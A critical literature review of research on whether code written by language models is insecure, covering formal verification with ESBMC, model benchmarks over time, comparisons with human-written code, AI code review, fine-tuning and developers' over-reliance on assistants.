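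Attackers have an easier job than defenders because they can concentrate on one target indefinitely, while defenders who run automated attacks on their own live system must avoid bringing it down. Attackers may also have a better model or faster hardware. Code that withstands today's models may fail against next year's, which Livshits calls a lack of "forward security". Training models to write safer code does not solve this either. One method raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92%, but 8% were still insecure, and the method may make the code work less well.

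Tihanyi's approach has an advantage here because the verifier, ESBMC, checks every input within its bound rather than a sample of them. The advantage shrinks on large programs, where ESBMC may need to use a low bound or may run out of time.

Livshits's second objection is that verification keeps interrupting the programmer. Many people now program by prompt alone, which is called "vibe coding", and tend to accept whatever changes the model suggests. With verification, someone has to confirm that the specification is correct, settle ambiguities and decide what to do when a proof fails. Livshits expects this person to become the weakest point in the process unless all of it is automatic.

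The proposed alternative is to enforce security rules while the model is writing. Most language models write code from left to right, so it is too early to fault a half-finished program for not cleaning a user's input, since it may still do so later. Diffusion models, which draft the whole program and then refine it, would allow checks on the complete structure. Livshits adds that most security fixes are local, often only a line or two, so hard rules could insert a bounds check at each array access or clean any text sent to a web page. The idea is attractive, but it is still an untested research direction.

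### Who writes the specification

Livshits's second objection applies only partly to ESBMC-AI. The system's standard checks come from the rules of C, so programmers don't have to write a specification saying, for example, that an array index should stay inside the array. The objection still applies to checking whether the program does what it is meant to do, which passing the standard checks doesn't show.

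Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, try to close this gap with Astrogator, a system that puts a formal query between the prompt and the code. The query is precise enough to verify code against, but close enough to ordinary language for the user to confirm that it matches the request. Astrogator then compares the generated program's behaviour with the query. On 21 tasks in Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

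Generated programs can contain subtle faults that no check for memory errors would detect. For example, to change a setting called `key`, some programs searched a file for lines beginning with "key" instead of "key=", so they could also overwrite a setting called `keys`.

Councilman and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier can test only whether a program satisfies the specification, not whether it is correct in the sense that the user would accept it. They expect every program the user would accept to pass, along with some the user would reject, because people leave things out of specifications. For example, a user might ask to "create a file" at some location without specifying its owner or contents. The researchers have not solved this problem. They also doubt that their method would work for every language, and Ansible is much narrower than C.

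Livshits is unconvinced by Astrogator because developers still have to step in when the system cannot reach a verdict. I think this objection is right about people who accept every change without looking, but too pessimistic about a team that already reviews its code. Such a team could well find it easier to confirm a short query than to read the program.

The industrial cases in the survey by Dantas and co-authors show verification working, but mostly in expert hands:

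- In the Python specification of Ethereum's consensus protocol, ESBMC found a division by zero in a square-root function. The maintainers confirmed and fixed it.
- In Arm firmware for protecting confidential data, it found 23 violations that CBMC had missed.
- With Lockheed Martin, researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn written requirements into formal properties for ESBMC to check. Across nine systems, the accuracy was 46.5%, about the same as a NASA tool but with fewer false alarms.
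- For NVIDIA's OpenSMA code, the evidence is an entry in the version history from April 2026 that adds the test scaffolding ESBMC needs. The survey presents this as an industrial first, but the entry does not show what the checks found.

Cordeiro, ESBMC's lead developer, co-wrote the survey, made the OpenSMA entry and co-founded a company that sells a related tool. The survey discloses the conflict of interest and calls the Lockheed Martin result an early feasibility demonstration.

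These projects do little to answer Livshits. The Ethereum fault broke a rule that needs no custom specification, and the engineers involved work very differently from vibe coders. The Lockheed Martin project did have a language model write specifications, but accuracy was below 50%.

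## Whether the warning holds for newer models and real developers

Tihanyi and colleagues based their 62.07% figure only on models released in 2024 or earlier. If newer models no longer made such mistakes, the advice to check their code would be out of date.

### Results for newer models

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) tested 32 models from seven families. The researchers used *CWEval* (2025), a set of 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python that covers 31 types of software weakness (CWEs). Each task is to write one function that does something security-sensitive, such as unpacking an archive or writing to a log, but the instructions never mention security. Each model attempted each task 100 times, for a total of 380,800 programs. The researchers ran functional tests on each program and also gave it an input designed to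 trigger the weakness.

Their main measure is the functionality-security gap, the difference between how often generated code works and how often it both works and passes the security tests. On a single attempt, the gap for the newest models ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The change since the first flagship tested in each family varied a lot:

| Family | First flagship | Newest flagship | Change in gap (points) |
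|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax M3 | −5.6 |
| Qwen | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 | GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (not significant) |

The gap for OpenAI's models fell from 30 points to 13 in about two years, which is the best argument for waiting for better models. In every family, the newest flagship also wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first flagship did.

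A developer who keeps only code that works is clearly better off with Google's newer model. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working code 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94%. The share of code that both worked and was secure rose by about as much, so the gap between the two shares barely changed. That gap understates the improvement, because the proportion of working programs that were insecure fell from roughly 45% (about 31 out of 69) to about 30% (28 out of 94).

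Still, no model family closed the gap, and even 13% is far too high for unchecked production code. But the figure overstates the everyday risk, because every task in the set contains a security trap and most ordinary code does not.

More attempts narrow the gap, but in a way that makes checking more important. If p of the 100 programs for a task work, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen programs works is

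func@k = 1 − C(100 − p, k) / C(100, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The researchers calculate the same figure for programs that are also secure, average both over all tasks and subtract. Suppose that 90 programs for a task work but only five of those are secure. With one attempt, the gap for that task is 85 points. With 50 attempts it is only about 3, because at least one of the five will almost certainly be among them. The developer then has a secure program somewhere in a pile of mostly insecure ones, and needs a check to find it.

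C had the highest share of insecure code in 27 of the 32 models, which seems to support Tihanyi's focus on the language, but for a different reason. Santos de Moura and colleagues counted memory-safety tasks separately, and these had the lowest rate of insecure code in every model. C did badly on tasks such as building a web page from a user's input, where the model has to write its own function to make the text safe instead of using a single call, as it can in Python and Go.

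Libraries had a similar effect. When the task was to verify a signed token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure but only 4% of the Python ones, because the Python library does not decode a token unless the code specifies the algorithm. The researchers therefore advise developers to put safe library functions in the prompt.

The rates of two faults stayed near 100% in almost every model. One is log injection, in which an attacker adds a line break to a message to forge a log entry. The other allows a similar attack on the headers of a web response. Removing line breaks from the input prevents both. ESBMC would probably miss both for the same reason it misses SQL injection.

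Upgrading to a newer model can also bring faults back. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow among the newest models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakest categories. Some categories contain only one or two tasks, so these reversals could be specific to those tasks, but they are a good reason to repeat security checks after every model change.

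Santos de Moura and colleagues left out Claude and Llama because Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues had already followed both, along with GPT, on the same tasks in *Smarter, but Not Safer*. Allowing ten attempts per task, they found a final gap of 10 points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout. They call the progress of GPT and Claude marginal, at about five points, but that is roughly the change over a single GPT release. Over all four versions, they estimate progress of 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 for Claude, so the title fits only Llama, which showed no significant change.

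Neither study covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model after Sonnet 4.5. Both test single functions, while many developers now use agents that work on whole projects. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) found that security improved with capability across thirteen current models. But the strongest agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects.

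### How *Broken by Default* reached 55.8%

Blain and Noiseux (2026) report worse results in *Broken by Default*. They gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs. This is close to Tihanyi's figure, but partly by coincidence.

The prompts are ordinary requests, such as one for a C function that reads n integers into a newly allocated array, but Blain and Noiseux chose them from areas where mistakes are dangerous. The share of vulnerable programs was 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for handling input, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography. Each category has 100 prompts, so the overall rate of 55.8% is the average of these five rates, and a different mix of categories could have given almost any rate between 25% and 87%.

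The models were also mostly older or cheaper ones, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Blain and Noiseux left models such as Claude Opus for later work. They expect the results to hold for stronger models, but the longitudinal data give some reason to doubt that.

Their checker, COBALT, looks for suspicious patterns and then uses the Z3 solver to search for values that would trigger the fault. Z3 found such values in 1,055 cases, about 30% of the programs. The other 900 or so flagged programs only matched a pattern.

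Even the "formally proven" cases are weaker evidence than a counterexample from ESBMC. For example, `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` requests room for n integers. COBALT's formula lets n be any 32-bit number and checks whether the product can overflow. If n is 2³⁰ + 1 and each integer takes four bytes, the product is 2³² + 4. A 32-bit calculation reduces this to 4, so the program gets four bytes for more than a billion integers. ESBMC would follow the program's own steps to that line, including any earlier check that keeps n small. An ordinary 64-bit computer also does this multiplication in 64 bits, where the result fits, so the program would request about four gigabytes and get either all of it or none.

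Blain and Noiseux triggered six of seven selected faults in practice, including a SQL injection that extracted a made-up credit card number from a test database, so some of the faults are serious. But the study gives much stronger evidence that models leave out overflow guards than that half of their code is exploitable. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company Cobalt AI and conclude that formal verification should be mandatory for critical code, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

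The study suggests that developers who follow Tihanyi's advice with an ordinary scanner could miss many arithmetic faults. In an earlier round with 50 prompts, six common tools together missed 88 of the 90 faults that Z3 had confirmed. Some of these misses may be reasonable, because CodeQL, for example, usually warns only when it finds a path from an attacker's input to the calculation. A team that cares about arithmetic faults would still need another way to find them.

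### Comparison with human-written code

Tihanyi's figures have no human baseline, and people write insecure code too. In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) tried to compare code written by the model and by people in real use. They took 2,315 C, C++ and C# snippets from DevGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared publicly. After running four scanners and reviewing 114 files by hand, they confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. ChatGPT had written 31 of the vulnerabilities and users had written 25.

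They conclude from this that generated code is about as likely as human code to be vulnerable, but that doesn't follow, because the numbers are counts, not rates. If users had written a fifth of the snippets, for example, their code would be about three times as likely as generated code to contain a flaw. Users also often paste code into a chatbot because something is wrong with it, so it is not a typical sample of human work.

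Only about 2% of the files had a confirmed vulnerability, compared with 62% in FormAI-v2. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, a post about the study, argues that earlier work exaggerated the problem by using artificial prompts that often already contained partly vulnerable code. This is a fair criticism of some early tests of GitHub Copilot. It applies less to Tihanyi's prompts, which were artificial but contained no code.

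The 2% is also a minimum. Belozerov and colleagues usually reviewed only one file per conversation, and only if a scanner had flagged it. The snippets averaged about 19 lines, and many were too incomplete to compile. ESBMC, by contrast, counts any possible overflow or unchecked memory request in a complete program. The true rate of flaws that matter in everyday use is probably between 2% and 62%, a range too wide to be much help in budgeting for code review.

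### AI models as reviewers

Belozerov and colleagues then asked newer models to find and repair the confirmed flaws:

| Reviewer | Date of test | Flaws | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2024 | 32 | 18 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | 56 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 56 | 45 | 43 |

The models found about four in five flaws with a single prompt, which is a good result, and they did not need a complete program. They also found faults outside ESBMC's standard checks, such as a weak hash function and a command that an attacker could alter. A team with no verification expertise could start using this kind of review right away.

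The improvement since 2024 may be smaller than it looks, because the first version of the paper and its data were online before the second test, and the models could have been trained on them. Scanners had also already found all the flaws tested, so the results do not show how well the models find other flaws.

False alarms are the bigger problem. One file consisted of a single harmless line that wrote a fixed message to an error log. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each reported four types of weakness in it. The prompt included the words "must find security issues", which probably encouraged this. All the models reported additional problems in every file, but the researchers did not check how many were real, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from the study.

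Blain and Noiseux ran a similar test in which five models reviewed their own faulty code. The models labelled 70 of the 89 programs (78.7%) as vulnerable, with results ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have knowledge of these faults but do not apply it when writing code. That may well be true, but the test cannot show whether the models recognised the faults or just tended to call code vulnerable. All 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that gave that answer every time would have scored 100%.

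AI review still can't replace proof. When a model finds no problems, it may have missed one without the developer knowing, whereas a clean result from ESBMC rules out certain faults within its bound. But ESBMC covers far fewer kinds of fault, so for most teams a model's review would be a sensible addition to verification, and much better than nothing where verification is impractical.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

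If models know more about security than their code suggests, asking for secure code should help. Blain and Noiseux tried this on five models with 50 prompts, using instructions that specifically mentioned integer overflow. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 points and Llama 3.3 got two points worse, while results for memory allocation hardly changed for any model. This fits Tihanyi's view that asking for security achieves little, but it fits less well with Tihanyi's own example, in which GPT-4 wrote a correct overflow guard once the request named the fault.

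Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples, seems to make code safer than prompting does. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with three prompting methods on ten scenarios in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Fine-tuned models produced about 80% fewer weaknesses on average than the best prompting method. All the methods could eliminate SQL injection, but poor input checking was much harder to remove. Some fixes introduced new weaknesses, often in the code the model had added to clean the input.

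They measured weaknesses with CodeQL, but code with fewer warnings may no longer work. In *CWEval*, a model fine-tuned with the SafeCoder method wrote much less code that was both working and secure than the original model did. Kadam also found, more broadly, that security techniques reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of working, secure code.

Kadam also compared 66 techniques for improving code quality, including security, with simply generating several programs and keeping the one ranked highest by an automatic method. Only one technique clearly beat this baseline on its main goal, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. Many published gains may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the techniques themselves.

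### Over-reliance by developers

Tihanyi and co-authors tested programs as the model generated them, with no developer to edit or reject them, so their data cannot show whether developers trust assistants too much. On that question, their papers cite *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, a Stanford experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022).

Perry and colleagues gave 47 people a set of short programming tasks. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, and ended up with 33 people in the assistant group and 14 in the other. Two-thirds were undergraduates and only 15% were professionals. Everyone could search the web. These are the shares of secure answers on the five tasks that the researchers analysed:

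| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The C result does not really favor the assistant, because every secure answer from the group that used it left out the commas, only printed the number or did not work. The difference was clearest on the encryption task, where the researchers rated about 51% of the assistant group's answers as outright insecure, often because of a trivial cipher, compared with 14% of the others'. On the database task, 36% of the assistant group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others.

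On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did, even though their answers were usually less secure. Within the assistant group, those who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. Most of their secure answers also differed considerably from anything the assistant had suggested.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so 7% of it is one person. After the researchers adjusted for experience and security training, the effect across all tasks had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. None of the effects on individual tasks remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Codex was also far weaker than current assistants.

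A larger experiment found no such harm. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a small website in Python. One group had no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. Two researchers checked each program for four kinds of vulnerability and for safe password storage, and found no significant difference between the groups. The paper also reviews older studies, which had mixed results. In one, students who used an assistant wrote C code with at most 10% more security bugs than students who didn't, and in another, Copilot users did better on the harder problem.

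Jost and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. They also told all participants to pay attention to security, which a manager in a hurry may not do. Programming experience did improve security, and Gemini could not fully make up for a lack of it. This is probably the best evidence from any user study for Tihanyi's insistence on experienced engineers, although the experiment measured how well people write code, not how well they review it.

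Even professionals who know that someone will check their work have trouble writing secure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked on security tasks both with and without Copilot. It helped them write working code, especially on harder tasks. Nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it, so the faults are hard to blame on Copilot. Many developers did not realise that their final code was insecure, so their approval was not much of a safeguard.

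Most of the 14 developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Yet none mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed security problems that were not pointed out in the task. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that telling developers to be more sceptical will not achieve much, because these developers were already sceptical. A check that runs automatically would not depend on developers remembering to act on their scepticism.
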